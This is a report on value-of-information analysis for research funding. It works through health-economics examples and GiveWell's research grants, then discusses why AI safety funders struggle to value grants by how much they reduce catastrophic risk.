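# Obstacles to formal value-of-information analysis for AI safety grantmaking

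## What does a value-of-information calculation require?

Value of information (VOI) is how much a decision can be expected to improve if you learn something before making it. A health service that is unsure whether a new drug works can buy the drug now, refuse it now, or pay for a trial and decide afterwards. VOI analysis estimates what the trial would be worth. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study of spending on the Great Barrier Reef, traces the method to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work on statistical decision theory at Harvard in 1961. Health economists use it to decide which trials deserve funding, and the charity evaluator GiveWell uses a simple version for its research grants. Funders of AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, rarely calculate VOI.

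Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest of these funders, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. These figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest of rough estimates, puts the next largest, Longview Philanthropy, at $350 million for 2026.

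AI safety grants pay for technical research, policy work and training. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy projects it wants to fund, including technologies for verifying international AI treaties and advocacy for better model specifications. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a separate programme for training. A single grantee may do all three. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, planned to use its support to expand its technical team from 15 people to more than 30, open a governance division and start fellowships, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

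Funders can get information from the research they fund and from investigating which grants to make. A funded experiment might show that a method for monitoring AI agents fails, and an AI company might then drop the method. As an example of the second kind, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funding would be if they did. The answer would help funders decide how fast to spend. Coefficient Giving also has a team working out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

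The arithmetic is the same for a grant's results and for research into grants, but the two inform different decisions. The results of a safety experiment may matter mostly to a company or a government, whereas an investigation of grant options informs the funder's own choice. Better information could, in principle, improve that choice a lot. EA Funds, for example, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. But investigation takes staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main limit on its work, and it has been shortening its grant investigations.

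### Net benefit and perfect information

Health economists have standardised the calculation. In 2020, their professional society, ISPOR, published two good-practice reports. Elisabeth Fenwick led an introduction for people who fund research or decide which treatments to adopt, and Claire Rothery led a methods guide for analysts. The methods guide covers four measures, all calculated from net benefit.

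Net benefit is the value of an option's outcomes minus its costs, in one common unit. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, write it as

NB = λY − C

where Y is the health gained, C is the cost, and λ is what the decision-maker will pay for one unit of health. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is. At £20,000 per QALY, a treatment that adds a tenth of a QALY and costs £1,500 has a net benefit of £500.

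Nobody knows Y and C exactly, so the analyst describes the uncertain inputs with a probability distribution. Without further research, the best the decision-maker can do is choose the option with the highest expected net benefit. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from removing all the uncertainty before choosing:

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]

Here E means the average over everything that might be true, and max means picking the best option. The two terms differ only in the order of these operations. The decision-maker picks after learning the truth in E[max NB], but has to pick before learning it in max E[NB].

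Take a standard treatment with a net benefit of zero and a new treatment B that may be better or worse.

| What is true of B | Probability | Net benefit of B per patient | Net benefit of standard treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works well | 0.6 | £2,000 | £0 | B |
| It works badly | 0.4 | −£2,000 | £0 | Standard |

Without further information, the decision-maker picks B, because its expected value of 0.6 × £2,000 − 0.4 × £2,000 = £400 per patient is above zero. With perfect information, the decision-maker would use B only if it works well, which is worth 0.6 × £2,000 = £1,200 per patient on average. EVPI is the difference, £800 per patient, or £8 million for 10,000 patients. It comes entirely from the 0.4 chance of avoiding a £2,000 loss per patient.

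No study for this decision can be worth more than £8 million, so a funder can turn down a £10 million trial without looking at its design. A positive EVPI is therefore a necessary condition for running a new trial, as *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a paper on alcohol trials among HIV patients in East Africa, states. It is not sufficient, because real trials cost money and leave some uncertainty.

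### Information that cannot change the choice

Suppose B, in its bad case, still gains £500 per patient. The decision-maker is just as unsure which case is true, and the two cases are still £1,500 apart, but B now beats the standard treatment in both. Choosing now is worth 0.6 × £2,000 + 0.4 × £500 = £1,400. Choosing with perfect information is worth the same, so EVPI is zero. Jackson and colleagues explain this using the "opportunity benefit", the difference in value between the option a fully informed decision-maker would choose and the one chosen today. If both are the same option, the opportunity benefit is zero, no matter how much anyone has learned.

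VOI differs from ordinary scientific interest because it depends on whether the answer could change the decision. Resolving a large uncertainty may therefore be worth nothing, while resolving a small one may be worth a lot if the current estimate is close to the point where the choice would change.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) applies the same test to some of the uncertain inputs while the rest stay uncertain. In the original example, the cost of treatment B might also be uncertain, equally likely to be £300 above or below the estimate. If the decision-maker learned only the cost, B's expected net benefit would become £100 or £700. Both are above zero, so the decision-maker would still choose B, and the EVPPI of the cost is zero. The EVPPI of B's effectiveness is the full £800, so research money for this decision should go to studying effectiveness rather than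 cost.

### Imperfect studies and their price

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular, imperfect study. The analyst has to work it out before the study exists, so the procedure is to imagine every result the study might produce, update the probabilities on each, note which option would then look best, and average:

EVSI = E[max E(NB given the study's data)] − max E[NB]

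Suppose a trial of B gives the correct result 80% of the time, whether or not B works well. The probability of a favourable result is 0.56. A favourable result raises the chance that B works well from 0.6 to about 0.86, and B's expected net benefit to about £1,429. An unfavourable result lowers the chance to about 0.27, so the decision-maker switches to the standard treatment. Deciding after the trial is therefore worth 0.56 × £1,429, or £800, compared with £400 for deciding now. The EVSI is £400 per patient, half the EVPI.

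A weaker study, right only 60% of the time, is worth nothing because neither result would give the decision-maker a reason to switch from B. A favourable result would raise the chance that B works well to 0.69, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.5, at which B and the standard treatment tie.

The expected net benefit of sampling is the EVSI for everyone affected minus the cost of the study. For 10,000 patients the 80% trial has an EVSI of £4 million; if it costs £1.5 million, its expected net benefit of sampling is £2.5 million. A funder can compare several designs this way and pick the one with the highest figure.

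Multiplying by the number of patients looks like the easy step, but it often decides the answer. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, gives the affected population as

P = Σ P_z / (1 + r)^z

where P_z is the number of patients in year z and r is the annual discount rate. If the 10,000 patients in the example arrive evenly over ten years, a discount rate of 3.5% brings the £8 million down to about £6.9 million. The sum stops at the year when a price cut or a newer treatment is likely to make the decision obsolete. Analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years, and Vervaart advises testing how far the answer depends on the one chosen. A longer trial also uses up part of its own horizon, since patients treated before the results arrive cannot benefit from them.

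### A trial worth paying for

Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, applied all this to SWiM, an online self-help programme for people who have just finished a weight-loss course and are likely to regain the weight. A small feasibility study had estimated a 3.86 kg difference between SWiM and usual care after six months, with a confidence interval that just included zero. There was no direct evidence about longer periods, so four experts used a four-hour workshop to turn that result, along with evidence from similar programmes, into probability distributions for the effect at 12 and 24 months.

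The researchers drew 3,000 sets of inputs from these and other distributions and ran each through a model of 50,000 simulated people, which estimated how changes in weight would affect diabetes, other illness, health-service costs and QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, SWiM had a 65% to 80% chance of being worth its cost, depending on the group of patients. They then simulated 3,000 possible outcomes for each of 24 trial designs, which combined six patient groups, 500 or 2,000 participants, and one or two years of follow-up. Twelve designs were worth more than they cost. The best would recruit 2,000 people from all the weight-loss services and follow them for two years.

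The table gives the results for trials of that size and length, each costing £2.57 million.

| Patients who had completed | Eligible people per year | EVSI per person | Total EVSI over ten years | Expected net benefit of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weight-loss programme | 89,742 | £20.47 | £15.8m | £13.2m |
| Diabetes prevention | 53,000 | £29.39 | £13.4m | £10.8m |
| Behavioural weight management | 18,323 | £20.58 | £3.2m | £0.7m |
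| Digital weight management | 14,268 | £14.16 | £1.7m | −£0.8m |
| Specialist weight management | 5,446 | £16.12 | £0.8m | −£1.8m |
| Diabetes remission | 960 | £20.15 | £0.2m | −£2.4m |

A trial among diabetes-remission patients is worth almost as much per person as the winning design, but only 960 people a year would benefit, too few to justify it. Breeze and colleagues concede that forecasting these numbers is difficult, but they estimate that about 15,000 users a year would be enough to justify a trial, far below the 89,742 they expect to be eligible. The workshop is probably a greater weakness, because the whole result depends on distributions from four experts, fewer than the literature on such exercises recommends.

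The £13.2 million also leaves out the health that patients would forgo if the authorities held back a promising treatment until the data were in. Breeze and colleagues subtract only the cost of running the trial, whereas Vervaart would subtract both. SWiM already has an expected net benefit of about £295 per person, so withholding it from everyone eligible would forgo some £26 million a year, twice the net benefit of the best trial. The published figure is appropriate for a health service that offers SWiM during the trial and withdraws it if the results are bad.

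### What the analyst needs to be given

The calculation needs five inputs, and health agencies can usually supply them.

1. A fixed list of options. Before it evaluates a treatment for the National Health Service, NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, writes a scope that names the treatment, the alternatives and the patients.
2. An agreed outcome with a price. NICE's manual uses QALYs and asks for net health benefit at £25,000 and at £35,000 per QALY.
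3. A probability distribution for whatever is uncertain, from trials and reviews where they exist and from structured expert judgement where they do not.
4. A known population and time horizon.
5. A decision-maker who will act on the result.

People in health dispute these inputs too, though they mostly argue about which number to enter and seldom about what kind of number it should be. The price of a QALY is partly political. NICE explains that the British government decided on the present range, which replaced one of £20,000 to £30,000. The change was the first formal increase since NICE was established in 1999, and it came alongside a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The evidence for distributions can also be weak. Vervaart reports that of the 229 cancer-drug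 appraisals NICE carried out between 2011 and 2022, 158 relied on trials in which fewer than half the participants had died, so analysts had to extrapolate most of the survival curve. Finally, a decision-maker who intends to act on bad news may find it hard to reverse an approval.

Health funders also don't use the method everywhere they could. Minelli and Baio (2015) complained in *Value of Information* that consensus among experts and other interested parties still settled most research priorities. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (2026), a systematic review, found only three published analyses in a field of very expensive treatments.

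## When does the method work for a charitable funder?

GiveWell, which funds health and poverty programmes in low-income countries, has brought VOI from health agencies into philanthropy. In 2025 it made 18 grants, totalling about $39 million, specifically to get information that would improve its later funding decisions, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*. That was about 9% of the $418 million it granted that year. One grant paid for a survey of who eats iron-fortified flour in six Indian cities, and GiveWell used the results when it decided to renew the programme's funding. GiveWell expects its total grantmaking to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), so a good study could redirect more money.

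*Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder* (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025) describes the VOI framework as "one input" into whether GiveWell funds new research.

### A $2 million study, line by line

GiveWell's benchmark for comparing programmes is the good done by giving cash to very poor people. A programme rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as cash. Dan Brown uses this scale in *How does research affect philanthropy?* to value an imaginary trial.

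| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the study | $2 million |
| Money moved to the programme each year after a good result | $10 million |
| Years of funding | 10 |
| Chance of a good result | 30% |
| Cost-effectiveness of the programme after a good result | 11x cash |
| Cost-effectiveness of what the money would otherwise fund | 10x cash |
| Value of a dollar given as cash | 0.003355 units |

A good result would lead the funder to move $10 million a year from programmes worth 10x to one worth 11x. The gain of 1x equals the value of giving away another $10 million in cash each year, or about 33,550 units. A good result has a 30% chance, so the expected gain is about 10,065 units a year. Brown puts the present value of ten years of these expected gains at roughly 82,000 units. Dividing by the $2 million cost gives 0.041 units per dollar, about 12 times the value of cash.

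Brown leaves out the discount rate, but the total implies one close to 4%. At that rate, ten annual payments of $1, starting a year from now, are worth $8.11 today, and 10,065 × 8.11 is about 81,600. The units cancel, so the whole calculation fits on one line:

0.30 × $10 million × (11 − 10) × 8.11 / $2 million ≈ 12.2

The study has to beat 10x, because GiveWell could spend the same $2 million on existing programmes. Its EVSI equals the good that about $2.43 million would do at 10x, so the expected net benefit of sampling is worth about $430,000, which is a thin margin. GiveWell would do better to skip the study if the chance of a good result were below about 25%, or if a good result meant 10.8x instead of 11x.

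Brown's version replaces the thousands of simulated trial results in the SWiM study with a single judgement, the 30% figure. This makes it much quicker, but its answer can't be better than that guess.

### Counting bad news

Brown's example counts only the value of a favorable result. GiveWell also counted the value of a disappointing one when it assessed a real trial of eyeglasses, to which it would contribute $3.8 million. It already rated eyeglasses at 11x to 15x and thought it would probably fund some distribution without a trial, so a bad result could prevent a mistaken grant. About 70% of the trial's estimated value comes from moving money away from eyeglasses, and 30% from moving more towards them. GiveWell estimated a 54% to 70% chance that the trial would change nothing, depending on its future funding bar (the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant).

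GiveWell then reduced the total by 20% for the risk that a misleading result would lead to the wrong decision and by 10% because someone else might pay for the trial within a few years. It added 20% for the benefit to other funders and researchers. The final figure was 13x.

That figure may be too low, because the spreadsheet appears to apply one probability twice. With a 10x bar, GiveWell estimates a 70% chance that it would fund eyeglasses without the trial, at $34.4 million a year. It uses the 70% to calculate the chance that the trial makes it withdraw, then uses it again to cut the sum withdrawn from $34.4 million to $24 million. It treats the chance of extra funding the same way. Applying each probability once would double the value of the information under all three funding bars it considered. The correction would strengthen the case for the trial, but it is large for a model with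 only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Two trials that moved money

New Incentives gives small sums of cash to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their infants to be vaccinated. In 2017 GiveWell guessed that the programme was about five times as cost-effective as cash, but was very uncertain how much it raised vaccination rates. According to GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* (2018), an increase of 6.1 percentage points would make the programme competitive with the charities GiveWell already recommended, and an increase of 17 points would make it a strong candidate for more money. GiveWell rated the grant that kept the programme running during the trial at 3.2x cash, against 2.4x for the alternative use of the money.

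The trial covered 167 clinics. Uptake rose by 14 percentage points for the measles vaccine, 16 for the tuberculosis vaccine and 21 for a combined vaccine against five diseases. Brown reports that the effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and that more than $100 million in grants followed. By July 2025 the total since 2020 had passed $120 million, according to GiveWell (2025).

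Brown gives the cost of the trial as $4 million. That leaves out a $5.9 million operating grant in 2017 and a further grant of up to $1.9 million, which GiveWell (2020) made to keep the programme running while GiveWell reviewed the results. The total was therefore closer to $12 million, though part of it paid for vaccinations that were valuable in themselves. The later funding seems to have been well spent. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) estimates that an initial $17 million grant averted about 8,000 deaths, twice as many as GiveWell had predicted, mainly because the programme cost less than expected.

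The second trial led GiveWell to withdraw its recommendation of No Lean Season in 2018. The programme offered interest-free loans to rural workers in Bangladesh so that they could travel to find work in the months before harvest. GiveWell had named it a top charity in November 2017, while a larger trial was still under way, and estimated that it was roughly five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. That trial found no effect on migration. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* explains that GiveWell had expected the programme to produce 80% of the migration seen in an earlier trial, and lowered this figure in its model to 40% after the result. The change halved the estimated cost-effectiveness.

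GiveWell had contributed $250,000 to the trial and would otherwise have sent the programme about $5 million a year. The result was useful even though nobody could say why the loans had failed, because GiveWell only needed to know whether to keep funding the programme. The researchers suspected that staff had offered the loans to people who would have travelled anyway, but severe floods might also have been to blame, or the programme might not work at scale.

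Brown chose these two cases to illustrate how research can redirect money, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. GiveWell's probabilities imply that most studies do not redirect its funding, and the average return on its research includes those studies. An account of what all 18 of the 2025 grants changed would be much better evidence than two successes.

### When the answer would not matter

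Value-of-information analysis can sometimes show in advance that research isn't worth funding. GiveDirectly gives unconditional cash to poor households, and GiveWell once used its programme as a benchmark. In *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, Sam Nolan estimated the value of knowing exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is when choosing between GiveWell's charities. That knowledge was worth almost nothing, because GiveDirectly was almost certain to be less cost-effective than the alternatives. A dollar of research would pay for itself only if it guided $7 trillion of grants.

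In a later analysis, Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao put probability distributions on the cost-effectiveness of five charities and calculated EVPI for each. The last column of the table gives the largest share of its budget that a funder should spend to learn the true cost-effectiveness of each charity on its own.

| Charity | Mean units of value per dollar | 95% interval | Most worth spending on perfect information |
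|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 0.061 | 0.047–0.082 | 0.75% |
| New Incentives | 0.052 | 0.014–0.117 | 10.3% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 0.038 | 0.023–0.062 | 0.4% |
| Malaria Consortium | 0.032 | 0.020–0.045 | 0% |
| GiveDirectly | 0.004 | 0.002–0.007 | 0% |

New Incentives accounts for nearly all the value of information because its estimated cost-effectiveness is very uncertain and close to the highest. If its true cost-effectiveness were near the upper end of its interval, it would easily beat Helen Keller International, and a donor would want to switch to it. Eliminating the uncertainty about all five charities would be worth at most 11.3% of the budget. Nolan and colleagues suggest spending about a tenth of that amount on research, since real research is imperfect. They assume that all the money goes to whichever charity looks best, and admit that they lack a good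 model of how GiveWell actually divides it.

The 7 trillion figure should not be taken literally. A commenter on Nolan's first post pointed out that it confuses confidence within an argument with confidence in the argument itself. The chance that the model is badly wrong must be far greater than one in several trillion. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) later raised the estimate for GiveDirectly to between three and four times the old figure, well above the top of Nolan's interval in the table. Nolan was still right about the decision. GiveWell did not change its grantmaking, because it believed that the programmes it was funding were still at least twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly.

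A funder's bar can move closer to a programme's estimated value, though. GiveWell generally used a funding bar of 8x in 2025 and had lowered it to 6x by May 2026. A programme worth 3x to 4x is much nearer to 6x than to the 10x in Brown's example, so information about how to improve it has become worth buying. In November 2025 GiveWell funded three pilots, for $4.6 million in total, to learn whether a modified version of the programme could reach 6x. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* describes one in Uganda that combines cash with new footbridges.

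### Where GiveWell gets its inputs

GiveWell can do these calculations because it has a version of each of the five inputs that health agencies use. Its funding bar replaces a fixed list of options. GiveWell checks whether a programme is above or below this one number, rather than comparing it with everything else it might support. It sets the bar partly by how much money it expects to have (GiveWell, 2026), and it describes the estimates on either side of the bar as "extremely rough".

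GiveWell also controls most of the money that a study might redirect. Donors let it allocate about 95% of the funds raised in its 2025 reporting year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Its control is incomplete because Coefficient Giving, historically the largest donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends, can reject a proposed grant. But GiveWell has shown that it will act on bad news. It dropped No Lean Season about a year after endorsing it, and the 2017 budget for New Incentives set aside $634,660 to close the programme if the trial went badly.

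Trials supply much of the evidence, usually within a few years, but they may not measure the final outcome. The New Incentives trial measured vaccinations, and GiveWell did not think measuring deaths as well would be affordable. GiveWell could rely on other research to link vaccination to lives saved. It only assumes a time horizon of ten years of funding, which it says it has not "explored in depth at all".

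The common unit took the most deliberate work. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and GiveWell needs moral weights, its term for the relative values of different outcomes, to express a child's survival in this unit. It used to value preventing the death of a child under five at 47 units. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. Their answers implied 143 units by one method and 318 by another, and GiveWell settled on 100.

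GiveWell then refined its weights for different ages, giving 60% of the weight to a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% to years of life lost and 10% to one staff member's earlier valuations. GiveWell (2020) did not think there was an "objective right answer". The current figure for a child under five is 116. Someone who preferred 318 would value saving a child's life almost three times as highly and rate health programmes much higher relative to programmes that raise incomes.

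In 2019, about 38% of respondents chose saving children's lives over every cash sum offered, up to $10 million, and the result depends heavily on how GiveWell treats those answers. In January 2025, GiveWell granted IDinsight another $299,083 to review newer research and test better questions. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell estimated a 15% chance that, if it funded a full new survey, the answers would change the 116 figure by more than half.

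## Can funders agree on what a safety grant achieves?

GiveWell can compare vaccinations with footbridges because it converts both into one unit. To do the same, an AI safety funder would need to know how much a grant lowers the risk of catastrophe (Y) and what each unit of that reduction is worth (λ). The grant's net benefit would then be λY − C, where C is its cost. Health economists argue about λ but can usually estimate Y, which for them is a health gain, from trials. AI safety funders have no agreed figure for either.

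### What a lower risk is worth

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They infer this from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs have to offer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applied the figure to human extinction caused by AI, counting only people now alive. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person.

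Jones then asked how much a society should spend over ten years to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. In the model, the risk left after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

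| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

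These figures look much too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values survival, after discounting, at about 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 of a year's income. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both were measured in years, the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best baseline spending would be zero. Counting one future generation triples the value of survival in the model, which would raise the return on the first dollar to about $1.25 and make some spending worthwhile. The $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, but the case for spending anything at baseline would then depend on whether future people count.

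In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the model for leaving out what the safety money would buy and whether extinction is worse than the deaths of all the individuals. Some catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of political power, might kill nobody, so a price per death would assign no value to preventing them.

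In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley also make a case that does not rely on future generations. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to cut by at least 0.1 percentage points the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth at least $646 billion after discounting. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

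The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar. It covers the whole package, so an AI safety funder cannot tell how much of the benefit to credit to AI work. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost.

### Pricing a one-in-a-million reduction

Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves an expected 8,200 lives. The table shows the value of this reduction at $10 million per life and at $5,000 per life, which is roughly what the best health charities spend to save one.

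| Who counts | Equivalent lives saved | At $10 million per life | At $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8,200 | $82 billion | $41 million |
| People now alive and one future generation, weighted as in Jones | 24,600 | $246 billion | $123 million |
| 100 trillion future people | 100 million | $1,000 trillion | $500 billion |

The lower price is about right. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life through its 2022–2024 funding for the Against Malaria Foundation at $5,500, which would make the reduction worth $45 million to people now alive. The higher price, $10 million, reflects what Americans would pay to protect themselves rather than what a donor would have to spend to save a life some other way. A foundation that can choose between malaria nets and AI safety should use the lower price, because nets could save the same number of people,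 8,200, for $45 million. Anthony Barrett's work on catastrophic risk, covered later, avoids setting a price.

The 100 trillion figure is a cautious estimate of how many people are still to come, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, as quoted in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025). Their main estimate is ten billion times larger. Shulman and Thornley object that a government guided by such numbers would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. A private foundation spends its own money and doesn't need voters' consent, so this objection doesn't settle what a foundation should count.

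Discounting can also reduce the value given to future lives, and better data can't settle which rate to use. At 3% a year, a life saved 200 years from now counts for less than 1/360 of a life saved today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) weights all human generations equally, so its main model uses a discount rate of zero over a horizon on the scale of a million years.

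All these calculations assume that the future will be good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* questions this, because forecasts of far simpler things become unreliable within decades. If good and bad futures are equally likely, their values cancel and only the deaths of people now alive count. The paper tests the idea on an existing estimate for a $250 billion programme to prevent biological catastrophes. The programme is then less cost-effective on five of six estimates than GiveWell's top charities, which save a year of life for about $100. If the chance of a good future is 50.1%, the programme beats them on four of the six. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point, too small to measure, therefore reverses the recommendation.

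This doubt is weaker for AI safety than for pandemic prevention. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in some AI scenarios a long-lasting civilisation exists whether or not humans stay in control, so safety work might make that civilisation better rather than make it possible. This argument applies to grants that affect how AI systems treat people, but less to a grant whose only benefit is preventing extinction.

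### From a grant to a lower risk

Even funders who agreed on the value of survival would have to estimate how much each grant contributes to it. For a technical research grant to contribute, a researcher has to develop a method and publish it, an AI developer has to adopt it, and the method has to prevent a catastrophe. Each step must also be one that would not have happened without the grant.

To study how grants to training programmes affect careers, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023 who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them for the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team supported. University groups were named most often, by 25%. The survey is useful evidence that these programmes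 reach people, but it left out those who attended them and went into other work, and respondents can only guess what they would have done otherwise. Asya has no rigorous way to compare the value of this work with that of direct research.

A funder can count papers and can sometimes trace a method into a developer's published safety documents. It is much harder to show that the developer would not have found the method anyway. The last step, from safer practice to lower risk, has no track record, because no catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley define has happened.

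Analysts can still guess every step. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, did so for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance that was part of Oxford University when Open Philanthropy made the 2018 grant. Sempere assumed

- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, before 2030
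- a 30% chance that, if so, it happens in Britain
- a 90% chance that, if so, the company DeepMind builds it
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI.

Multiplying 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 gives a reduction in risk of 16.2 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Sempere published 8.1, apparently after also multiplying by the initial 50%. A second version, which used ranges instead of single numbers, gave 52 basis points, although the listed ranges imply an average between 5 and 6.

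Both slips are easy to correct, but the estimate of a five-point improvement is harder to fix. Sempere based it mostly on former GovAI head Allan Dafoe's move to a senior strategy post at DeepMind, and thought a better estimate might be anywhere from less than 0.5 points to more than 5. The chain also omits the researchers GovAI trained who went to work elsewhere.

### Counting research years

Some analysts estimate how much research a programme will produce, but not how much that research will reduce the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems cope with inputs designed to make them fail. The models adjust each expected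 year of work for the type and ability of the researcher and the relevance of the topic. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* evaluates four student programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The results ranged from 4.7 QARYs per million dollars for the Atlas Fellowship to 340 for undergraduate research stipends. A companion estimate put a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, at 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 6,000 times the figure for Atlas. That implies the event produced about 150 QARYs, which is hard to believe.

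The ranking also depends on when research is most useful. In the models, a research year loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so one research year today is worth about six done eight years from now. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, because later researchers will have better AI models to study, one research year today is worth only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of a student who will finish a PhD in eight years.

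QARYs are easier to estimate than changes in extinction risk, and a programme can check some of the inputs by following up its participants. But the unit gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so funders cannot use it to compare a fellowship with a campaign for regulation. The relevance weight also brings the original problem back, because the analyst has to choose it before starting. If a study showed that a popular line of research would never make AI safer, the study's main effect would be to lower that weight.

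A funder could instead use the share of people who credit a programme with their career, as in Coefficient Giving's survey. This requires fewer assumptions but leaves out what those people went on to achieve. It also counts all of them as successes, even those whose work makes matters worse.

### Grants that might raise the risk

Some safety research may speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which can attract investment and encourage competitors. Lashkari made a related criticism of Jones's model, which treats safety spending as separate from AI spending even though most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

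The same dispute arises over training. One person whose career Asya presents as high-impact went from running a student safety group to a job at OpenAI. Someone who thinks that OpenAI's work makes catastrophe more likely might consider that move harmful. Asya accepts that building up the field can do harm, but expects well-run efforts to be very positive on average.

VOI could be most useful when funders disagree about whether a grant helps or harms, because the answer would change the decision. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. At $5,000 per life, the grant is worth $40 million after costs if it helps and −$42 million if it harms. The expected gain is $7.2 million, so the funder would make the grant. Perfect information would let the funder decline the grant if it would cause harm,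 so EVPI is 0.4 × $42 million, or $16.8 million. At $10 million per life, EVPI is $32.8 billion.

If the possible effect were only one in a hundred million, the good case would save 82 lives. At $5,000 per life, that is worth $410,000, which is less than the grant costs. The funder would therefore refuse the grant whether its effect was positive or negative, and learning the sign would be worth nothing. At $10 million per life, EVPI would be about $328 million. The dollar value placed on a life can therefore determine both whether research on the question is worth funding and how much to spend on it.

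### Harms nobody has listed

EVPI averages over every possible state of the world, so the analyst needs a list of those states. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can complete that list for advanced AI. AI may cause a kind of harm nobody has thought of, whereas regulators assessing a drug that might damage the liver know what liver damage looks like and roughly how harmful it is, and need only estimate how often it will occur.

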